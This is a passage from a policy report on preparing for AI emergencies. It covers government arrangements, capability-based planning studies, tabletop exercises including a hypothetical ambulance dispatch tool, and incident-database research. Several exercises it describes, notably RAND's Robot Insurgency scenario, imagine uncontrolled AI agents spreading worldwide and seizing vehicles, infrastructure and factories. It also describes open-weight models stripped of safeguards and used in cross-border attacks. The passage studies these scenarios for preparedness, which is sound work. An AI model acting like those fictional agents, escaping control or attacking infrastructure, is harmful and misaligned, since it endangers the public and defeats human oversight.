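The newest American arrangements are mostly voluntary. At the end of September 2026, the White House presented an executive order on AI and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

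The Super Intelligence Force is designing a channel for incident reports but has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders warned that delayed notification by companies "will not be tolerated", but no new laws or rules were discussed at its first formal meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case concerned visa applications that Anthropic's agents had filed. The last was filed in August, so the case showed how the task force handles a disclosure rather than an emergency.

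In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. It is still unclear which federal body would command the response to an AI emergency.

In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how partners can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which protections apply to that information, and what CISA does after receiving it (CISA, 2025). Senders can label information under the Traffic Light Protocol to show recipients how widely they may share it. CISA's *JCDC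 AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) encourages other critical infrastructure operators to use the guidance.

Dark Reading's *CISA's AI Playbook Pushes for More Information Sharing* notes that taking part is voluntary. The playbook would be useful if attackers had tampered with the dispatch tool, because the vendor and its customers would need to compare evidence quickly. But it deals with cybersecurity, so it probably doesn't cover the dispatch case as it stands.

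Older plans for cyberattacks divide the work more clearly. A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, put the FBI in charge of pursuing attackers, what is now CISA in charge of helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence support. For significant attacks, the agencies form a joint group, as they did after the SolarWinds hack was discovered in 2020. The directive does not assign a lead agency for harm that involves no attacker.

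### Arrangements in Europe and China

The EU has stronger legal powers. For example, the Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

The EU would rely on general arrangements to coordinate its response to a crisis. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires EU countries to take part in EU-CyCLONe, a network that coordinates the response to large cyber incidents. EU governments can also activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response for any kind of crisis, as they did for migration in 2015 and Covid-19 in 2020. It organises meetings and shared reports, but it can't order a company to do anything.

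In Britain, a lead department takes charge of each kind of emergency. For the most serious ones, ministers meet in a committee called COBR, as they did in 2017 when the WannaCry attack disabled hospital computers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can also make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services or communications. The Act doesn't mention AI, but that wording could cover an AI emergency. Ministers can use the power only if existing law might be too slow or too weak, and they didn't use it even for Covid-19.

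Britain also has the AI Security Institute to provide technical advice. The institute has published evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

China's Emergency Response Law sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four levels of severity. It generally gives the lead to the lowest tier of government that covers the whole affected area. Rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, much sooner than European and American AI laws require. In July 2026, the chair of an AI conference in Shanghai called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI risks and for international crisis-management mechanisms, but this created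 no duty.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Used in a real event? |
|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | No | Yes, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications |
| CISA's AI playbook | No | CISA tested a draft in an exercise |
| US cyber directive (PPD-41) | On federal agencies | Yes, after the SolarWinds hack |
| EU power to restrict or recall a model | Yes | Available only since August 2026 |
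| EU political crisis response | Sets procedures but gives no power over companies | Yes, for migration and Covid-19 |
| British emergency regulations | Yes, once ministers make them | Not even for Covid-19 |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Yes | Yes, for disasters and disease |

Governments have used only general plans in large emergencies. No AI-specific arrangement has been tested in an incident on that scale.

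### Deriving capabilities from scenarios

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. From 2008 to 2020, Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic first, but the government didn't plan for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is too unpredictable for this method, and asks instead what a government would need to be able to do across many scenarios.

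The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, the use of AI in biology, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. They then picked three yes-or-no features for each class. For cyberattacks, these were whether anyone intended the harm, whether access to the AI capability was concentrated, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The researchers looked for scenarios to fit the eight possible combinations in each class and ended up with 28 or 29 in total (the paper gives both figures). Working through the combinations makes it harder to plan only for the threat of the moment. Of the 15 national planning scenarios the US government drew up in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism.

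The researchers defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed system, and listed 65 of them. For each scenario, they asked whether the capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without causing severe side effects.

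Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions could do this in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed systems could do it in 32%, the highest share. Coordination therefore seems useful in many crises but decisive in few, so a government that invested only in coordination could still be unable to stop the harm.

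The team judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the rated capabilities in advance. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62%, and narrowest for cyberattacks, at 36%. The smaller gap for cyberattacks is plausible, because governments have had decades of practice with them.

The study also identifies tasks that no institution is responsible for. In 2026, Britain's Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of the country's national response capabilities, but no body has the job of working out what an AI crisis would require across departments. Reporting laws leave a similar gap, because they set out what companies must send but not how the state will check a report, compel a company to act or contain the harm. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two low-cost steps, which are naming a lead institution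 for each class of crisis and reviewing existing contacts with developers, vendors and allied regulators.

The ranking is weak evidence. The team did the rating itself, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. Its method may also have favoured coordination, because raters assumed that the government had the later capabilities each one leads to. Mobilising institutions could therefore score well even if the government had no way to contain a model.

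### Why planning together is difficult

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), an earlier paper by the same lead author, offers an explanation for these gaps. It argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies and governments should do together when prevention fails. Each company has a reason to leave preparation to others, because one that funds standby staff or slows its work bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people had to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger threshold lay, they contributed too little, even though they all preferred to avoid the catastrophe.

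The argument uses no new data and relies on analogies with nuclear safety, where countries share a scale for classifying incidents; public health, where they must report certain events within a fixed time; and American infrastructure, where a designated agency leads each sector. These examples support agreeing on roles before an incident. They are less useful for showing how to do that for AI because, as Mengesha acknowledges, AI harms have vaguer boundaries and the older systems took decades to build trust.

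Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they would commit. The authority would then compare the plans. In the dispatch case, it might find that the vendor expected the developer to restore the old model, while the developer planned to delete it.

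A company could file an impressive plan that it has no means or intention of carrying out. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Someone would still have to establish during a crisis that a trigger had been met, which again requires technical advice from outside the company.

### How prepared countries appear to be

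The World Internet Conference report assesses 24 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Germany, France and Italy. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information up to the end of August 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and placed the country in one of five tiers for each indicator. The report describes the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

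| Indicator | Share of countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of risks | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | About a fifth |

On this evidence, countries are better at watching for AI risks than at acting on them. But the researchers counted only rules and plans that address AI explicitly, and ignored general cybersecurity law, so a country would get no credit for a cyber agency that could already handle an AI-driven attack. Governments also keep some emergency plans secret, and the researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence. The low scores therefore show a shortage of published AI plans, and countries may be better prepared than the scores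 suggest.

### AI-specific powers or existing plans

Supporters of AI-specific emergency powers, such as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, want officials to be able to intervene in the AI system itself. Cyber, health and disaster laws usually let officials act on a hacked network, an infected person or a flooded town. They may not let officials halt a model that has not yet harmed anyone, or order a cloud company to search for copies of it. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot gives this view some support. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 rated capabilities indispensable, so a government that lacked even one legal power might fail.

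The case for extending existing emergency plans to AI incidents is that emergency services mostly deal with effects. A hospital treats poisoned patients the same way whether a chemist or an AI model designed the poison. Staff already know these plans, and a separate response system for AI incidents would add another body to disputes over who is in charge. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, offers indirect support. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents well below the level of a national catastrophe and recommends building resilience in firms, infrastructure and local government, as civil defence and counterterrorism planners did. If most incidents are of that size, general resilience will be needed far more often than emergency powers, though this isn't an argument against having those powers.

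Governments could also abuse emergency powers. A government could use a vague power over AI to punish a developer it disliked or to shut down a service its critics relied on. Time limits can reduce this risk. British emergency regulations, for example, lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

### A cross-border attack with an open-weight model

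Suppose a developer publishes a capable model's weights and someone removes its safeguards. Agents running on altered copies then break into hospital and ambulance computers in six countries. The copies run on rented servers in three of those countries and in a seventh country that refuses to help.

Orders to the developer, or to websites that host the weights, wouldn't stop the copies already running. Ordering cloud companies to disconnect the agents would help more, but three of the countries under attack have none of these companies' servers on their territory. Mengesha and colleagues note that a country can more easily cut off computing power inside its borders. The cloud companies would also need a way to recognise altered copies without reading all their customers' work.

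Existing cyber plans would work better in the first few days. Hospitals could isolate infected computers and switch to paper, while national agencies exchanged technical signs of the attack. Police could ask for evidence through the 24-hour contact points that members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must maintain. The contact points wouldn't help much if the seventh country was outside the convention, as Russia and China are. Each country might also treat its attack as a separate crime, because no plan makes anyone responsible for finding out whether one model is behind all six attacks.

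If the model had instead helped someone create a dangerous pathogen, plans for public health emergencies would apply whatever the cause of the outbreak. Countries must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international public health emergency. That duty covers the outbreak, but no comparable rule requires a country to warn others about the model.

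In both versions, the existing cyber or health agency should lead, with a few narrow new powers. Developers and cloud companies should have to help it identify copies of a model, and it should be able to order those copies taken offline for a limited time. Countries should also agree to warn one another about dangerous models, as they do about diseases.

These additions might not be enough if altered copies had spread to rented servers but hadn't yet attacked anyone. A cyber plan that takes effect only after an attack would give officials no reason to act. They would need the power to act on evidence of danger alone, and their own engineers to judge that evidence.

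## How scenario exercises test readiness, and what they have found

A written plan for an AI emergency can have gaps that nobody notices until somebody tries to follow it. The named contact may have left, or two managers may each believe that the other can switch the tool off. Organisations can find such problems cheaply with a tabletop exercise, a discussion of a fictional incident that involves no live systems. Participants say, in role, how they would respond, and a facilitator tells them what happens next.

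### How a tabletop exercise works

In *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology*, a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues (2026) divide the work of running an exercise into six phases: initiation, design, preparation, execution, evaluation, and acting on the findings. They expect a tabletop exercise to last two to eight hours and take four to eight weeks to plan.

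Planning should start with an objective that participants could easily fail to achieve, such as having a night shift suspend a ranking tool within 15 minutes. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is unsuitable because hardly anyone can fail to do it.

An exercise's objective determines who should take part. If it concerns a particular decision, the person who would make that decision in a real incident should take part, because anyone else can only guess what that person would decide. Participants can also play someone else's role, which helps them understand that person's problems but is weaker evidence of what that person would do.

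The scenario is a short account of how the incident begins. The facilitator then advances the story with "injects", pieces of new information prepared in advance. A good inject forces a decision. For example, if a reporter who will publish in 20 minutes asks whether software ranked the call, somebody has to answer or refuse. Announcing only that journalists are interested is less useful, because the group can agree to monitor the situation.

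During the exercise, a notetaker records each decision, who made it and what they knew at the time, and any questions nobody could answer. The organisers use these notes to write an after-action report, which should list the gaps they found, with an owner and a deadline for each.

ENISA's guide classes tabletop exercises as discussion-based, as distinct from operation-based exercises, in which people carry out parts of the response in a simulated environment. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who has the password to the control panel, but staff have to try the password in a drill to find out that it has expired. Zacharis and colleagues recommend discussions for organisations with small budgets or new plans. They allow 16 to 32 weeks to plan a drill of one or two hours, though an ambulance service should be able to arrange to switch off its ranking tool on a quiet night sooner than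 that.

### The dispatch case as a one-hour exercise

Small organisations can use simpler exercises. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is a facilitator's guide to 60-minute exercises for three to five people. Its list of problems covered by the exercises begins with unclear accountability, followed by misleading AI outputs, effects on staff, supplier risk, and legal and reputational exposure. In one of its three scenarios, a chatbot gives customers misleading information, much like the one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

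The centre's advice would suit an ambulance service. The facilitator needn't be senior or an expert, and participants first see the scenario on the day of the exercise. The discussion should avoid how the AI works. If someone says "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The centre also warns that participants may focus on fixing the tool or blaming the vendor, which would let them avoid asking who at the ambulance service should have acted.

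The dispatch case fits the centre's timetable, which has 10 minutes of briefing, 10 of initial discussion, 30 of new developments and 10 to agree on actions. The participants are a night shift manager, the medical director, the head of IT, the service's lawyer and a facilitator, who also answers for the vendor. The scenario begins at 2 a.m. on day 9. A supervisor has compared several slow responses to cardiac calls and suspects the ranking tool. The group discusses whether this is an incident and who can declare one. The facilitator then introduces four developments.

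| Minute | New development | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2:40 a.m.: A man with chest pain is ninth in the queue. The chief executive isn't answering the phone. | Authority: who may switch the ranking off now, and who may switch it back on? |
| 27 | 9 a.m.: The daughter of a patient who died asks why the ambulance took so long. | Notification: who tells the families, the vendor and the authorities, and what may they say? |
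| 35 | Noon: The vendor offers to install a repair within the hour. It will overwrite the current settings. | Evidence: what must somebody save first, and who can make the vendor wait? |
| 42 | Fourteen months later: The families sue. The vendor argues that dispatchers were free to ignore the ranking. | Liability: who might have to pay, and which records show whether staff could really overrule the tool? |

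The group will probably agree quickly that the shift manager has the authority to switch the ranking off. The facilitator should then ask whether she knew that before tonight, where it is written down and whether her login allows it. The medical director may say that she would back the shift manager afterwards, but a manager who expects to need backing may hesitate to switch it off.

The lawyer may want to delay notification until the cause is clear, while the medical director wants to tell the daughter everything immediately. They should find out who has the final say, even if they don't settle the argument in eight minutes. The facilitator should also note if nobody thinks of calling the vendor, because other ambulance services may need a warning.

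The vendor's offer is easier to handle if the group has already switched the ranking off, because an hour's delay to copy the settings then does little harm. If the group left the ranking on at 2:40 a.m., patients remain at risk while it saves evidence. The facilitator should therefore hold participants to their earlier decisions instead of starting afresh with each development.

The 14-month jump lets participants see those decisions from the families' side. If nobody saved the rankings, the service may be unable to show what its dispatchers saw. If managers have criticised staff for overriding the tool, the vendor's argument will be easier to answer, but the service's own position will be worse. The lawyer should also know whether the service's insurance excludes harm caused by AI. If she doesn't, she should read the policy the following week.

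The centre suggests recording up to three priority issues and one to three actions that the organisation could realistically take within a few months. For example, the medical director could promise that by 1 March shift managers will have written authority to suspend the ranking. The organisation would probably never make most of the improvements on a list of 20, even though such a list would look more thorough.

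The centre also asks facilitators to set a no-blame rule. This makes it easier for people to admit what they don't know, and the group can still name the person who must fix the problem. The written record creates a legal risk, however. If an after-action report shows that nobody can stop the tool at night, managers do nothing, and a patient dies a year later, the family's lawyers would want that report as evidence of negligence. A lawyer may advise managers to keep the report vague, but fixing the problem would better protect both managers and patients.

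### The main exercises on AI

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours, and over 50 AI specialists from companies and public bodies took part, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). It simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the exercise took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and that CISA didn't disclose the details of the simulated incident.

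A second exercise that year tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The objectives on CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page mostly concern sharing information and improving response plans. CISA sensibly used the lessons to write the playbook, but it is hard to tell from a finished procedure what went wrong during an exercise.

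The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference and infrastructure weaknesses. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events and that it seemed impossible to write one covering them all.

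In 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held an exercise at the Munich Security Conference about a fictional pandemic that someone had caused with the help of AI. It was the fifth in a joint series for senior leaders from government, industry and civil society (NTI, 2025). NTI concluded that existing security regimes aren't equipped for such threats, although governments would have several opportunities to intervene.

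RAND has published more detailed results from three sets of exercises. Robot Insurgency is the closest to the subject of accountability. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times in 2025 with different people and reported the results in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

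In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, officials learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The participants' advice in the first half depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. The United States couldn't easily do all of this at once, so they also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible,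 such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

All four groups also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they doubted the government knew which machines those were or could switch them off selectively. Two groups discussed what to ask the public to do. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared civilians would wreck machines the country needed to recover.

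*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI had merely strengthened existing biological threats or fundamentally changed them, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

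The most recent set of exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed it with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the exercises, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country were asked to play cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of governance and harming a strategic asset.

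This complication is useful because a government that investigates a company it has funded is also partly investigating itself. In the second half of the exercise, a competitor releases a model with similar abilities, published weights and few safety constraints, so the government can no longer solve the problem by restricting FlowGPT alone.

### What recurred

Four problems came up in more than one exercise, but none of them was a main finding of all three RAND sets.

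| Problem | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift | European sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed threshold | Not a main finding | When to escalate against or deter other actors | When cyberattacks become a national crisis |
| Dependence on AI companies | Government might need their experts | Not a main finding | No trustworthy check on the developer's account |
| Uncertain attribution | Determined the preferred response | Not a main finding | Not a main finding |
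| Slow international contact | No ready channel to China | Not a main finding | Negotiations too slow for the crisis |

The exercises' findings on thresholds concern different kinds of decisions. The European officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, which a rule agreed in advance could have prevented. In Viral Uplift, the thresholds concerned escalation and deterrence. A rule for alerting a ministry when three hospitals report the same failure would not help a president decide when to threaten another country.

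Dependence on the developer is the most important of the four for accountability. The European officials had no independent way to evaluate FlowGPT, so they relied on its developer's voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments. They suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more information. In Robot Insurgency, participants noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need those companies' help to analyse a rogue agent. This would create a conflict of interest if one of them had built the agent.

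The attribution problem was partly built into the exercises. Robot Insurgency withheld the culprit's identity, and the Institute for Security and Technology gave its participants deliberately ambiguous intelligence, so it isn't surprising that both groups wanted to know more. The useful finding from Robot Insurgency is that not knowing who was responsible ruled out so many responses.

The evidence on international contact is somewhat better, because mostly American and European groups reached similar conclusions in different scenarios. Every Robot Insurgency group thought the United States would have to cooperate with other countries, including China, and wanted a back channel set up beforehand. The European officials also debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. But an exercise that compresses a crisis into two short discussions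 will make almost any negotiation look slow.

The three sets aren't fully independent evidence either. RAND researchers worked on all of them, and one researcher, Gregory Smith, co-wrote the reports on both Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift. He also co-wrote *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), about another exercise with a simulated National Security Advisor. Participants in the same fictional meeting may ask for similar things partly because of the meeting's format.

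### Compensation, evidence and legal responsibility

The exercises rarely covered what would happen to victims afterwards. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five plans that participants wanted, none of which concerns compensation or legal liability, although the scenario opens with 26 deaths. Participants discussed the public mainly as people who might panic or need instructions. Compensation isn't among the main findings of Viral Uplift or the European sessions either. It could have been a useful topic in the European scenario, since victims of the cyberattacks might have sought it from the state that had funded the model.

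Participants in Robot Insurgency discussed evidence only as a means of choosing a response. They wanted to capture and analyse copies of the AI agents, and to identify their origin or owner. This evidence could later support a claim by the families, but only if somebody preserved it. Participants also discussed ways to attack the agents, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A pulse strong enough to disable a data centre could also destroy much of the evidence in it.

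These omissions are understandable, because ministers in the first week of a crisis have more urgent concerns than lawsuits, and RAND designed its exercises to study national security. But some decisions made that week determine what a court can establish two years later. An exercise can show this by moving the scenario forward in time, as the dispatch exercise does, without asking ministers to argue a legal case.

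Public health officials have rehearsed legal questions before. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2009 study that combined teaching sessions with a tabletop exercise on legal preparedness. The researchers measured participants' confidence in the public health system's legal preparedness and looked for areas of law that needed improvement.

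An exercise on AI accountability would also have to involve several organisations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for AI-specific exercises that test detection and coordination between providers and deployers. Its examples all involve an attacker: theft of a model, malicious inputs and tampering with training. A faulty update would be just as useful a scenario. The ambulance service, the vendor and the developer could each send the people who would handle a real incident, and someone should play a bereaved relative who keeps asking for an explanation. If none of the three can say who should answer the relative, the exercise has revealed a gap that separate exercises might have missed.

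### What an exercise can prove

Exercises are much better at revealing gaps than at proving readiness. If the shift manager, the medical director and the head of IT can't say who may switch off the ranking, the exercise is enough to show that the service has a problem. Correct answers from all three show only what they would say at a table during office hours, with no lives at risk.

A gap found in an exercise is convincing only if the participants were people who should have known whether a plan existed to fill it. Smith and colleagues report that 50 people took part in Robot Insurgency, 17 of them current or former government officials. The rest were analysts, who made up 11 of the 12 participants in one run. An analyst playing a cabinet member may not know of a plan that exists, and the same caution applies to Huang's remark after the Washington simulation. The European sessions are stronger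 on this point because all the participants were senior officials, although they too were playing jobs above their own.

How participants are selected can also affect how seriously they take a threat. RAND invited people from offices that deal with AI or national security, and others who had shown an interest in AI policy. That is sensible if the aim is an informed discussion, but a real cabinet would include ministers who know little about AI and might doubt for days that a rogue agent was possible.

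The scenario affects the results at least as much. An exercise about a pandemic led to a request for biological surveillance, and one about AI agents that had infected the world's networks led to requests for secure communications and backup systems. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control. A different scenario on the same theme might have led to different requests. When Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities across many scenarios, the ratings varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. These ratings were preliminary, but they are a reason not to base a plan for loss of control on a single scenario.

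RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency and, in some runs, give participants a capability that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution. This would be closer to an experiment than asking people what they want. If groups with the capability still can't agree on a response, it may be less valuable than participants thought. The four original runs don't allow a strict comparison because the team made small changes to the scenario between them.

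Researchers have found it hard to predict even which teams will do well during an exercise. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 learners, mostly students, in 23 teams. In five sessions of about 90 minutes each, held in the Czech Republic and Estonia, the teams handled fictional cyberattacks and tried to reach up to 18 milestones. The researchers rated the kind of thinking each milestone required, on a standard scale from recalling facts to creating something new, and compared it with the most demanding thinking shown in each team's emails.

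Teams were less likely to reach a milestone when their thinking didn't match what the milestone required. Each step of mismatch, up to two, cut the odds of success by about 35%, so one step would reduce a 60% chance of success to about 49%. But the mismatch measure explained only about 4% of the variation in results. It may also be somewhat noisy, because the researchers gave the highest mismatch score to milestones without emails, and many of those were simple tasks that needed no email.

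A statistical model that used the emails' text and the software's activity logs did better. When comparing a milestone that a team had reached with one that a team had missed, it rated the reached one as more likely about 80% of the time. This could help an instructor notice a struggling team. But Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational, so they don't show that different emails would have helped. They suggest helping teams to think at the intended level instead of making the injects more complicated. For the dispatch exercise, that means asking the shift manager to decide whether to stop the tool rather than to recite the policy on stopping it.

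This evidence doesn't show whether people who do well in an exercise also do well in a real emergency. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. It found that most of the research concerned exercises that didn't systematically collect data even on what participants had learned. Chambers and colleagues describe research on how exercises affect real emergencies as underdeveloped. Ten of the 15 studies they reviewed evaluated a single exercise, and only six reported enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

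The closest evidence for an ambulance service comes from research on emergencies with many casualties. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies and sorted them by what they measured.

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions, such as satisfaction | 10 |
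| Knowledge or confidence | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Later behaviour at work | 2 |
| Results for the organisation | 3 |

Many studies measured several of these things. Only three looked at later behaviour or results for the organisation, and only one of those examined the response to a real attack.

In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises a week apart, a discussion attended by 108 people and a real-time simulation of a suicide bombing and gun attack at the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared. They said it had helped them follow the new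 plan for distributing patients among hospitals and support colleagues who hadn't attended.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate this finding when they call it "strong objective evidence". Months after the attack, they measured how prepared people felt, but they had no independent measure of how well each person had performed. Most people at the discussion were commanders, who might have felt better prepared anyway. The comparison combined both exercises, so it can't show how much the discussion alone contributed. The study is still better evidence than a satisfaction survey, because the respondents had used what they practised in a real emergency.

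Manchester also shows that problems found in an exercise can go unfixed. The public inquiry reported in 2022 that a police-led exercise a year before the attack had shown that the police duty officer could become overloaded and fail to keep the other emergency services informed. The same thing happened on the night of the bombing, and fire crews didn't reach the arena until more than two hours after the explosion. Skryabina and colleagues note that health services often identify the same lessons repeatedly, both in exercises and in real emergencies.

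An ambulance service could check for this by repeating the 2:40 a.m. development six months later with a different shift manager. It should then hold a drill on a quiet night in which that manager has to switch off the ranking herself.

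## What records of real incidents show about accountability

Records of real AI incidents show what people did afterwards, or at least what journalists reported, while exercises show what people expect to do. Several studies from 2026 use public incident databases to look for signs that organisations monitored their systems, investigated failures and answered for the harm.

### Signs of legal duties in 480 incidents

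Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, asked whether duties to monitor AI systems and report failures leave visible traces when those systems cause harm. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and then removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

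Software searched each incident's news reports and database fields for words linked to nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a voluntary NIST framework for managing AI risk. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as signs that a company had withdrawn a system. It then marked each provision as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

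| Duty or practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitor a system after release (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Report a serious incident (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which it applied |
| Withdraw or suspend the system (NIST framework) | Some such action in 57.5% of incidents |
| Data protection duties (GDPR) | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |

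The word "non-compliant" is misleading here. The AI Act became law only in 2024, and its main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so few if any of these organisations were legally required to do what the software checked for. Mumtaz and colleagues also treat missing information inconsistently. They count it as non-compliance with the AI Act when news reports don't mention monitoring, but mostly as insufficient evidence under the GDPR when reports don't mention data protection measures. They haven't yet compared the software's labels with the judgement of legal experts.

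Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those, 21 showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with about 24 of the other 456. This comparison is partly circular, because the software treated how an incident came to light as evidence of whether the organisation had been monitoring. An organisation that caught a fault with its own monitors would therefore nearly always pass. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, which is that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general.

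### What organisations, courts and regulators did afterwards

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, another public archive. A language model read one news article per entry, listed the responses the article reported and sorted them into 32 types, with up to five types per entry. It found no reported response in 2,803 entries, and nine more were dropped because of formatting errors, which left 6,893.

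| Reported response | Share of classified entries (range across the databases) |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police, a regulator or a government | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
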